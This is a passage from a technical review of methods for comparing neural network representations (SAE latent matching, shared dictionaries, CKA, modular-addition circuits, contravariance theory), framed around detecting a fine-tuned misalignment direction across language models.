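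Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activations well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was active on fragments inside longer, often foreign, words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

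The rate depends on the SAE's design and training. Larger SAEs and those with more active latents per token agreed less, while longer training increased agreement. The figures above are for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token and set the rest to zero. Older SAEs that penalize the sum of activations were more stable, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared. Lan and colleagues also found that similarity depended on SAE quality. Two briefly trained SAEs for Pythia 70M had an average SVCCA of 0.376 at the same layer, compared with the 0.70 between two different Gemma models.

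A cross-model match rate needs to be compared with a same-model rate measured by the same rule. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.45 between SAEs for different models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and 0.77 between two SAEs for the same Qwen3 model. The same-model figure comes from a single pair of SAEs, but it suggests that a substantial part of the cross-model shortfall from 1 is not due to differences between the models.

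So if a researcher found a latent for harmful advice in Qwen's SAE and none in Olmo's, Olmo might still represent harmful advice. Training several SAEs for each model would reduce the risk of missing it, but the result with nine SAEs shows that some risk would remain.

### Three meanings of "the same latent"

Paulo and Belrose compared the directions of latents, and Lan and colleagues paired latents by when they are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish these two kinds of similarity from a third, similarity of effect. With $f_j$ for a latent's activation and $w_j$ for its decoder direction, scaled to length one, the first two are

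$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k)=w_j^\top w_k,\qquad s_{\text{act}}(j,k)=\frac{\mathbb E[f_jf_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[f_j^2]\;\mathbb E[f_k^2]}},$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over inputs. For the third, one removes the latent's contribution $f_jw_j$ from the layer, records how the model's output changes on each input, and compares these changes for the two latents in the same way.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two simple constructions that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely. In the first, a layer's activation always points in one direction $g$, with varying strength $z$. One latent is active only when $z$ is at most 2, and another only when $z$ is larger. Together they reproduce the activation exactly. Both have $g$ as their decoder direction, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0.

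In the second construction, the activation is $z(g_1+g_2)$. One latent writes $zg_1$ and the other writes $zg_2$. The two latents always activate together and equally strongly, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder similarity is 0 because $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular.

Similarity of effect depends on both of the others and on the rest of the network. If the later layers act as a fixed linear map $J$, then

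$$s_{\text{effect}}(j,k)=s_{\text{act}}(j,k)\cdot\cos(Jw_j,\,Jw_k).$$

Under this assumption, latents that are never active together have an effect similarity of zero. But latents that are always active together may also have unrelated effects, because $J$ can map their directions to different outputs. Even latents with nearly identical directions can have opposite effects. For example, if $w_j$ is proportional to $(1,\,0.1)$ and $w_k$ to $(1,\,-0.1)$, their cosine similarity is 0.98, but if the later layers ignore the first coordinate, the two latents push the output in opposite directions.

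These definitions apply to SAEs trained on the same model. Comparing decoder directions across two models would require fitting a map between the models, so most matching relies on activation similarity. Comparing effects requires a common output, such as the scores both models give to the same words. Matching by activations alone does not test similarity of effect, which is the kind most relevant to mechanism. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test on the model's output alongside how many have similar decoder directions. In DINOv2, a vision model, a larger share passed in layer 11 than in layer 6.

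### Split and absorbed features

All of these definitions compare one latent with one other, but two SAEs may divide the same information into different numbers of latents, which is called feature splitting. For example, one SAE might have a single latent for medical advice, while another might have separate latents for advice about drugs and about diet. A one-to-one pairing matches the broad latent with one of the narrow ones and leaves the other narrow latent without its correct match.

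Suvorikova and colleagues handle this with optimal transport, the method behind the soft matching that Khosla and Williams used for neurons. Soft matching gives every unit in a layer the same weight, whereas Suvorikova and colleagues weight each latent by its share of its SAE's total energy, where a latent's energy is $\mathbb E[f_j^2]$. The method moves all the weight from one SAE's latents to the other's, choosing how much to move between each pair so that, overall, weight moves between latents that are as similar as possible. A small added penalty spreads the weight more evenly and makes the solution unique.

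Suppose the latent for drugs carries 64% of the broad latent's energy and the latent for diet carries 36%. Their activation similarities with the broad latent are the square roots of these shares, 0.8 and 0.6. Neither looks like an excellent match, but the transport plan moves 64% of the broad latent's weight to the drug latent and 36% to the diet latent, so none is left over.

Feature absorption is a more awkward case. One SAE may have a latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". In a second SAE, the L latent may not activate on "lion" because the "lion" latent covers that word instead. If "lion" accounted for 20% of the first SAE's L latent's energy, the ideal plan would move 80% of that latent's weight to the second SAE's L latent and 20% to its "lion" latent. The paper proves both results for the latents involved when no others compete for the same weight. In a full SAE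 others do compete, so the shares are only a guide.

Two SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories, each have a latent that responds to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 99% of the first latent's weight moved to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight, so the second evidently covers something more. Pairing latents by best match would have matched the two without recording this difference.

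The comparison also depends on the text, since both the weights and the costs come from the latents' activations. The same TinyStories SAEs matched slightly less well on stories about families than on stories about animals. Rarely or weakly active latents match worst. In three larger models, the latents that together held about 10% of the energy accounted for 28 to 40% of the total mismatch. A latent for a rare behaviour could easily be among them.

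### Training one dictionary on several models

Another approach avoids matching altogether by training a single dictionary on several models at once. In a crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, all the models contribute to one list of latent activations, and each model has its own decoder:

$$f=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_m W^m_{\text{enc}}\,x_m+b\Bigr),\qquad \hat x_m=W^m_{\text{dec}}\,f.$$

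Latent 500 is then by definition the same latent in every model, but it has a separate direction in each. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. They look for latents whose decoder vector is long in one model and close to zero in the other. Others have since trained crosscoders across model families, including one on a Llama and Qwen pair that a later section discusses.

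A crosscoder needs all of its models running to compute $f$. Universal SAEs instead give each model its own encoder. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model produces the latents, and every model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from them. SPARC sums each latent's activations across all the encoders, selects the latents with the largest sums, and makes every model use those latents.

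SharedSAE is a more elaborate version of this idea. Ognev and colleagues trained it on four base models from different families (Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B). It has 32,768 latents, 128 of them active at a time. The four models split text into different tokens, a problem that had limited Lan and colleagues to models with a common tokenizer. To get around this, the training data for SharedSAE pairs activations by matching stretches of text. If "1989" is a single token in one model but "198" and then "9" in another, the procedure uses each model's activations at the end of the number. In 93% of cases, one token in each model was enough to make a match.

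Each model's encoder produces a list of nonnegative latent activations $a_m$. Half of the time, training selects the 128 latents with the largest values of

$$\sum_m\frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}.$$

Dividing by the length stops the model with the largest activations from dominating the selection. The other half of the time, one randomly chosen model determines the selection for all four, so that each encoder learns to work without the others. Every model then reconstructs its activations from its own values for the selected latents and, separately, from each of the other models' values after rescaling. The training loss adds up both kinds of error.

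When each model selects its own latents, SharedSAE explains 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, against 83.1% for separate SAEs, so it retains 96.6% of their performance. The table compares it with the alternatives, all trained on the same data. The last column gives the median correlation between a latent's activations in two models.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Correlation between models |
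|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.831 | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.00 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | not given |

SharedSAE's latents correlate 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate SAEs. All four models also select many of the same latents on the same text, an average of 59 of the 128. The two zeros understate the older methods' performance. In SPARC, Gemma on its own uses only about 7,700 latents while OLMo uses about 31,000, so rarely active latents dominate the median. Among the latents Gemma uses, SPARC's correlations are around 0.75. The correlations for SPARC and the universal SAE also come from shorter training runs than their variance figures.

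### How joint training can create agreement

A dictionary that requires the models to agree will find some agreement between them. For example, SPARC's median correlation is 0.94, the highest of any method, when the four models select latents jointly, but zero when each model selects its own. Most of this drop comes from latents that only some of the models use, which joint selection never picks. SharedSAE's correlation falls only from 0.90 to 0.79, so less of its agreement depends on joint selection.

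The training loss also contributes to the measured similarity. In an earlier version of SharedSAE, removing the requirement to reconstruct each model's activations from those of the others lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The number of a latent's top 50 text positions shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10.

Joint training also has a subtler effect that no selection rule would remove. The experiments with different random weights show that one model allows many dictionaries of about the same quality. Training separate SAEs picks one of these more or less at random for each model, whereas joint training searches for dictionaries that line up across models. Its results show that one set of latents can describe four models, with reconstruction 3 or 4% worse, but they don't show that any of the models computes with those latents.

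The small loss of accuracy is still informative, because forcing models with little in common to share latents should make reconstruction much worse. Ognev and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 512 known features. When the artificial models shared these features, the shared dictionary recovered them as well as separate SAEs did. When they did not, recovery collapsed. On Wikipedia articles, which were not in its training data, SharedSAE's latents still had a median correlation of 0.72.

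With real language models, some of the agreement may come from the text itself, as it can between untrained networks. The researchers compared descriptions of 90 latents, most of them chosen because they respond to more than a single token. For 88 of them, all four models' activations led to the same description. But 24 of the 90 latents were about particular words, 51 were about phrases or grammar, and only 15 were about topics and kinds of discourse. Training the same dictionary on untrained copies of the four models would show how much agreement the text produces by itself.

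The researchers also ran a check that depends less on the selection of latents. For the latents that all four models use, they compared the arrangement of the decoder directions, much as Lan and colleagues had done. RSA was 0.31, compared with zero for shuffled latents, and SVCCA was 0.34, compared with 0.17. These values are well above chance but much lower than the correlations between activations.

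The researchers also tested whether a model could be added later, by freezing a SharedSAE and training only a new encoder and decoder for the added model. When they left out each of the four families in turn and added it afterwards, it reached about 98% of the performance of its own separate SAE, and its latents correlated with those of the other models as strongly as if it had been included from the start. This shows that the dictionary isn't specific to the models it was first trained on. However, the test is less independent than it seems, because the added model's training uses the latents that the existing models select, which again rewards agreement.

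The latents are less similar across models in their effects than in when they activate. Ognev and colleagues added each of 280 latents to the activations of every model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched latents. The true similarity is probably higher, because the overlap doesn't count translations. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. In a smaller steering test with 12 latents, those for broad topics, such as geology, often made the models write about the topic, while those that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, had no such effect in any model. The researchers conclude that shared latents can be used to intervene in different models, but that each model uses them partly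 in its own way.

These dictionaries may well lack a suitable latent for misalignment, since nobody trained them to find it. SharedSAE was trained on the activations of base models on educational web pages, which contain little harmful advice in the style of an assistant. A search using texts about moral wrongdoing found a latent that also activated on texts about distress, and most strongly on words like "terrible" and "harsh". It seems to represent unpleasantness in general, so it might not activate at all on dangerous medical advice given in a cheerful, confident tone.

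Researchers could attach the fine-tuned Qwen and Olmo models to one dictionary, since the method also worked for a chat version of Llama. To keep the attachment training from creating the agreement itself, they could leave all harmful advice out of its text, then check whether the same latents become active when each model gives such advice. Agreement there would be much stronger evidence than agreement on text where the training had rewarded it.

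## When similarity of representation and similarity of computation come apart

Two models that activate the same latents on the same text may still use those latents differently in their computations. This is hard to check in a large language model because nobody knows its algorithms in full. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on arithmetic, where they can work out most of the algorithm and test whether similarity scores reflect it.

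### Two ways to add on a clock face

The usual test case is modular addition, which wraps round after a fixed number $p$. On a clock face $p=12$, so $8+6=2$. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add with $p=59$. The vectors that these networks learn for the numbers usually lie on one or more circles:

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

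The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. Consecutive numbers lie $k$ steps apart on it.

Zhong and colleagues describe two ways of getting from the circle to the answer. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. That requires multiplication, since $\cos(wa+wb)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$, and attention can supply it. The Pizza algorithm averages the two vectors:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Bigr).$$

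The average of the two numbers' positions on the circle points along half the sum of their angles, or in exactly the opposite direction. Later steps double the angle, which requires only something like an absolute value that ReLU units can easily compute. On the clock face, 8 and 6 lie at 240° and 180°. Their average points to 210°, and doubling gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or two o'clock. For 11 and 3, the average points to 30°, and doubling also gives 60°. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their average is the centre of the circle. Networks make up for this by using several circles. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

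The factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ makes a Pizza network less confident when the two numbers lie far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score called distance irrelevance, which is near 0 if the difference between the two numbers largely determines the network's confidence in the right answer, and near 1 if the difference has little influence. A network with fixed uniform attention scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. They concluded that the first used the Pizza algorithm and the second used the Clock, and that networks switch sharply between the two as their width and attention strength change.

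On this account, two networks can start from identical representations and then do different things with them. If their circles have the same frequency, linear CKA between the number vectors is 1. At the next step, the Clock's coordinates are the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$, while the Pizza's are proportional to $\cos wa+\cos wb$ and $\sin wa+\sin wb$. The product of any Clock coordinate with any Pizza coordinate sums to exactly 0 over all pairs of inputs, so linear CKA and every canonical correlation are 0.

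### The same algorithm with a similarity of zero

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a larger family of tasks, in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. Modular addition is one such task, and working out the result of two successive reorderings of five items is another. They concluded that the networks turn each element into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and find the element whose matrix matches the product. Every group has a fixed set of basic ways to write its elements as matrices. For modular addition, these correspond to the frequencies.

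All of Chughtai and colleagues' networks fitted this description, across seven groups and two architectures with four training runs each. But the random seed affected which matrix forms a network used, how many it used, and in what order it learned them. In 50 runs on reorderings of five items, networks most often used two forms, typically the same two, but some used more. One of the six available forms never appeared. Transformers used fewer forms than simpler networks, although they had more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the general principles recur but each network implements them somewhat arbitrarily. Strong universality, in which the same features and circuits recur, did not hold.

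Weak universality can produce a similarity of zero. Suppose one network adds modulo 59 with a circle of frequency 17 and another uses frequency 3. They use the same algorithm, but the linear CKA between their number vectors is 0, because cosines of different frequencies cancel. The nearest neighbours differ too: those of 10 are 3 and 17 on the first circle, and 30 and 49 on the second. Even the scores that the two networks give to the 59 possible answers are uncorrelated in the ideal case, although both networks always give the right answer the highest score.

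Real networks use several circles, so two networks may share some by chance. If each uses three equally strong circles and they share one, CKA is 1/3. If each network's three circles were chosen at random from the 29 possible ones, the two would share none 71% of the time.

The two circles become identical if we replace each number $x$ by $17x$ (modulo 59) for the first network and by $3x$ for the second. This relabelling preserves addition. But similarity scores always compare the networks on the same input, so they can't show that 10 plays the same role in one network as a different number does in the other.

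### Disputes over the algorithm itself

Even the "known" algorithms are open to dispute. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup of Chughtai and colleagues for reorderings of five and six items and reported a different algorithm, one that doesn't multiply matrices. In their account, the neurons sort reorderings into cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that put item 4 first, and use these to test which item ends up in which position. For five items, 25 such tests are enough to identify the answer among 120 possibilities. Both groups had supported their explanations with interventions on the networks, and Stander and colleagues took the disagreement as a warning that it is hard to be confident of an explanation even in this setting.

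McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the apparently different solutions all use the same abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A circle usually can't give an exact remainder, but it can narrow the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on it. The answer is where the sets from several circles overlap.

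McCracken and colleagues tested this on Clock networks, Pizza networks and simple feed-forward networks, each with one to four layers. In all of them, the input to most first-layer neurons was close to one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of $p$, as the theory predicts. The plan also fits the cosets that Stander and colleagues found, though McCracken and colleagues did not test the many groups that lie between modular addition and full reordering.

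McCracken and colleagues compare their plan to a textbook search method that one programmer implements with a queue and another with a linked list. On this view, Clock and Pizza could be the same algorithm at one level of description and different algorithms at a lower level. Whether that counts as a shared mechanism depends on what we want to use the plan for. We can use it to predict roughly how many frequencies a new network will learn, but not to determine which neurons to delete.

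Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock algorithm doesn't arise in practice. If a network added angles in its attention layer, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle. The researchers downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and looked at the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency. In both networks the pairs filled a disc, as they would if the network had simply added the two vectors, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. (A feed-forward network that receives the two vectors side by side had a different shape, a torus.)

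Here the geometry of a representation helped settle a question about mechanism, because the Clock algorithm should produce a particular shape at a particular step, and that shape was absent. Comparing two networks with CKA involves no such prediction. But different later steps could still use the same disc, and the difference in distance irrelevance between the two networks, 0.17 in one and 0.85 in the other, still needs an explanation.

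### Recurrent networks with different geometry and similar dynamics

The arithmetic examples of zero similarity are idealised. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found a milder version of the same pattern in thousands of trained recurrent networks, which keep an internal state and update it at every time step. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, covering four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of regularisation and 30 random seeds.

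In one task, the network had to remember the last signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels, which makes eight possible memories. The researchers looked for fixed points, states that the update rule leaves almost unchanged. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each memory, at the corners of a rough cube. Unstable fixed points between the corners steered the state to the correct corner when a new signal arrived. To compare networks, the researchers nudged the state away from each fixed point 100 times, recorded where it settled, and drew the result as a graph.

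SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings, but the graphs of fixed points were very similar across all the networks. Networks trained to produce a sine wave showed the same contrast. In the third task, adding up one noisy signal while ignoring another, the arrangement of fixed points did differ between activation functions. Simple networks kept the running total along one direction of their state, while more elaborate ones spread it over many. SVCCA also rated some trained networks as closer to untrained networks than to trained ones with a different activation function.

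Part of the agreement in dynamics follows from the task, since any network that holds eight memories for a long time needs about eight stable states. The unstable points and the routes between them are better evidence of a common solution. The researchers left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These made up under 10% of the networks in the memory task, but they are the most likely to work differently.

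### Large features can hide the ones that matter

A network's output may not depend on the high-variance directions that dominate SVCCA and CKA. For example, in the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed most closely, 119 of the 128 hidden neurons use one matrix form to compute the matrix for the combined element $ab$. Terms for $a$ alone and $b$ alone explain 77% of the variance in these neurons, while the term for $ab$ explains only 11%. Removing the terms for $a$ and $b$ did not change the network's loss, but removing the term for $ab$ raised it from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the loss from giving all 120 answers equal probability (4.8).

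Imagine a second network with the same terms for $a$ and $b$ but something unrelated in place of the term for $ab$. If each term spreads its variance evenly over the same number of directions, and we ignore the unexplained remainder, linear CKA between the two networks is

$$\frac{39.6^2+37.1^2}{39.6^2+37.1^2+11.3^2}\approx0.96,$$

where the numbers are the percentages of variance for $a$, $b$ and $ab$. The score is nearly perfect even though the networks disagree about the only term that affects the answer.

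Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) describe a general bias of this kind in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to compute several features of the same inputs. Simpler features and those learned earlier tended to take up more of the variance in the networks' representations, even when the networks had learned all the features equally well. Training puts little pressure on the networks to even out these differences, because the next layer can amplify a weak signal.

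The bias can also lower a score when two models share the complicated feature that determines their answers but one of them also has a large, simple feature.

### Language models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for a gap between representation and reasoning in language models. They gave 14 chat models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They added two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, to check the effect of scale. They compared activations at the last token of each problem.

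The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models got wrong. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. With the two largest models included, the figures were 0.901 and 0.839. Usama and Chang suggest that attention is the cause. On problems that fewer models solved, attention was spread more evenly over the prompt (a correlation of about −0.43 between the spread and the number of models that succeeded). A head that attends to everything equally averages the prompt, and such averages may be similar in any model. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the attention.

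Mathematics showed the opposite result, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang's post hoc explanation is that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike. The mix of subjects may also explain part of the overall gap. The gaps within the four subjects were 0.110, 0.084, 0.007 and −0.122, which average 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all problems are pooled. I would therefore treat the pattern as a finding about science questions and misconceptions, not a general rule.

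Usama and Chang also examined where in the network the models' representations are similar. They split each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs of models. They conclude that models encode a problem similarly but produce the answer differently. If so, explanations of how a model encodes its input should carry over to other models better than explanations of how it produces its output.

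I'm cautious about that conclusion because the probe may have detected that a problem looks easy, and that information needn't appear at the layer where the model's answer is determined. Elsewhere, the study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

Usama and Chang's causal test is even weaker. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another model's answers were correct with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the probe's directions changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another, and Usama and Chang infer that models share this information without using it. But a model doesn't need to predict whether it will be right in order to answer, so the test provides little evidence about whether models share the features they do use to solve problems.

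Untrained versions of the models had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang read this as evidence that a common architecture makes models similar at the start and that training makes them less similar. The comparison shows that a raw CKA of 0.6, or even 0.8, is no evidence of shared learning. But the untrained models may agree only because some prompts share words, so the comparison doesn't show that the similarity left after training is a remnant of the original one.

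### Moving an activation from one model to another

A more direct test is to map an activation from one model into another and see whether it has the right effect there. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports such a test, with a success criterion fixed in advance. A small network learned to map middle-layer activations between models. For each of 20 new questions, the mapped activation counted as a match if it was closer to the target model's own activation for that question than to its activations for the other 19. In three pairs of models, 45 to 50% of the questions produced a match, compared with 5% expected by chance.

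Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the mapped activations into the target model after the prompt "Answer:" and let it write 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the activations for the new text were closest to those for the original question. Each pair had 30 trials (ten questions with three random seeds) and 30 control trials that used the activation for a wrong question.

| Source and target | Correct match of mapped activations | Success after insertion | Success in control |
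|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair showed an effect, with 7 successes in 30 trials ($p=0.047$ after correction for three tests). This result is fragile because three trials on the same question aren't independent. The successes were also loose matches. For example, after the activation for "What is the square of 9?", the model wrote about the area of a triangle.

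The matching scores did not predict Mistral's failures. But the failures don't show that Mistral computes differently, since the method replaced a single activation in a heavily compressed model and may have been too crude. The study shows that similar hidden states don't guarantee a causal effect, at least with this method.

The study ran its untrained control only on Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, a pair that is not among the three above. The result was inverted for CKA, as it was for Usama and Chang, but not for nearest neighbours.

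| Models | Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 chat models (Usama and Chang) | CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| 14 chat models (Usama and Chang) | nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 (Cárdenas Piepereit) | CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 (Cárdenas Piepereit) | nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the result to a few dimensions with very large activations, which dominate CKA in trained models. The small sample probably matters too. With a few dozen words and layers hundreds of units wide, random matrices score above 0.8, so the untrained score may reflect no similarity at all. The large dimensions in the trained models would both distort the comparison and remove this inflation. This doesn't explain the chat model results as easily, because the untrained models in that comparison also shared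 more neighbours.

### The case for convergence: contravariance theory

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that such mismatches between representation and computation should become rare when the task is hard enough. Harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve the same hard task should be similar internally, down to single units. They mainly want to compare networks with brains, but their theorems are about pairs of networks.

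The two small networks from the background section both correctly detect when exactly one of two bits is on, for all four possible inputs. In a harder version of the task, the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the correct output is the absolute difference between them. Network A still gets this right because it computes $|a-b|$. Network B outputs 1 for the input (0.5, 0.5), where the correct answer is 0, so the harder task rules out its solution.

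Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem applies to two networks whose activations are related by an affine map at each of two successive layers. The earlier-layer units that the task uses must then match one to one, apart from scale. A ReLU unit's response bends where its input crosses zero, and an affine map can neither move nor remove the bend. If the map at the earlier layer mixed one network's units, the two networks' bends would be in different places, and no affine map could relate their activations at the next layer. More precisely, let $m$ be the smallest number of units that a network of this design needs in the earlier layer to reach a given loss, and $d$ the layer's width. If both networks reach that loss, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the units must match.

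A second theorem requires an affine map only at the final layer. If no layer has redundant units, the match extends backwards layer by layer. There are exceptions, but a random draw of parameters has zero probability of hitting any of them.

### Do large models meet the conditions?

The second theorem starts from the final layer, and it requires more than matching answers. Two modular-addition networks with different frequencies give the same answers, but the theorem doesn't apply to them because no affine map connects their output scores. It is more likely to apply to language models. Many words can follow a given text, and the lowest loss requires the right probability for each, which fixes the output scores up to a constant. Two excellent models of the same text should therefore have nearly the same outputs.

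Whether large models are free of redundant units is an open question. Yamins and Nayebi point out that larger models keep reaching lower losses, which suggests that they use their extra capacity. They present this as a reasonable starting assumption and propose pruning experiments to test it. Requiring that models have no redundant units is especially problematic when the models differ in size. If a model with 2,000 units in a layer reaches some loss, a model of the same depth with 5,000 needs at most 2,000 of them to reach that loss, so the first theorem guarantees a match for at most 40% of its units.

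Real models also match only approximately, and the mismatch can grow with each layer back from the output. Over 36 layers, growth by a factor of 1.1 per layer multiplies the mismatch by 31, and a factor of 1.5 multiplies it by more than two million, which makes the guarantee useless. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these factors for real architectures. Their guarantee also has exceptions, which have zero probability if parameters are picked at random, but training doesn't pick them at random and might favour some of the exceptional settings.

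In transformers, the one-to-one matching applies to parts of the MLP and attention layers. In the residual stream, where researchers usually look for misalignment directions, the theory predicts only an affine map. The theory also doesn't predict a high CKA. Duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves the computation unchanged but stretches the geometry of the representation, so two networks with the same units can have a low CKA.

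Some of the evidence fits the theory. The recurrent networks had easy tasks, which should leave room for different solutions, and Yamins and Nayebi cite later work in which harder tasks made the dynamics of such networks more similar. The higher similarity on solved mathematics problems also fits, if arithmetic allows few methods. But fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of bad medical advice is not a hard task in the theory's sense, so we can infer little from the theory, or from the platonic hypothesis, about the behaviour that such training adds.

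## Narrowing the comparison to one misaligned behaviour

Researchers have to measure the behaviour that fine-tuning adds because they can learn little about it from theory, and a similarity score for a whole layer is a poor way to measure it. If fine-tuning adds one new direction to a layer and leaves the rest unchanged, linear CKA between the layer before and after fine-tuning can stay above 0.97, even when the new direction is as large as the old ones.

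### How little a new direction changes CKA

Let $X$ be the centred activation matrix before fine-tuning, $K=XX^\top$ its table of dot products, and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalues of $K$, which are proportional to the variance along each direction. Their sum is $T$. Fine-tuning adds a unit vector $v$, perpendicular to all the old activations, with a strength on each input given by the centred list $z$:

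$$Y=X+zv^\top,\qquad YY^\top=K+zz^\top.$$

Suppose that $z$ is uncorrelated with every unit in $X$, so that $X^\top z=0$, and that the new direction carries a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the original variance, so that $\|z\|^2=\varepsilon T$. The numerator of CKA is then $\sum\lambda_i^2+\|X^\top z\|^2=\sum\lambda_i^2$, and the squared size of the new table is $\sum\lambda_i^2+\varepsilon^2T^2$. Hence

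$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum\lambda_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2+\varepsilon^2T^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+D\varepsilon^2}},\qquad D=\frac{(\sum\lambda_i)^2}{\sum\lambda_i^2},$$

where $D$ is the effective dimension used earlier to estimate CKA's baseline. With $D=20$, CKA is 0.999 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 0.976 for $\varepsilon=0.05$. In a layer with 20 equal directions, each holds 5% of the variance, so the second case adds a direction as large as any of them.

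If $z$ correlates with something the layer already encodes, as harmful advice might correlate with medical topics, CKA is even closer to 1. The formula therefore gives the lowest CKA that adding one perpendicular direction can produce. Replacing an existing direction lowers CKA more. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that replacing one component of a dataset with noise of equal variance reduces CKA to about $1-D\varepsilon^2$ in the notation used here, which is 0.998 and 0.95 for the two cases above.

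Adding the same vector to a model's activations on every input also leaves CKA unchanged, yet this is the standard way to steer a model towards a behaviour.

Measured values of $D$ vary a lot. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports 1.4 for the final layer of GPT-2 small and 23, 31 and 113 for three models whose variance is more spread out. Even with $D=113$, a direction with 1% of the variance leaves CKA at 0.994. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that $D$ depends strongly on the prompts but does not grow with a model's width, so Olmo's need not be larger than Qwen's. Small samples also bias the estimate downwards. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives an approximation under which a true $D$ of 20 would be estimated at about 14 with 50 inputs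 and 2,048 units.

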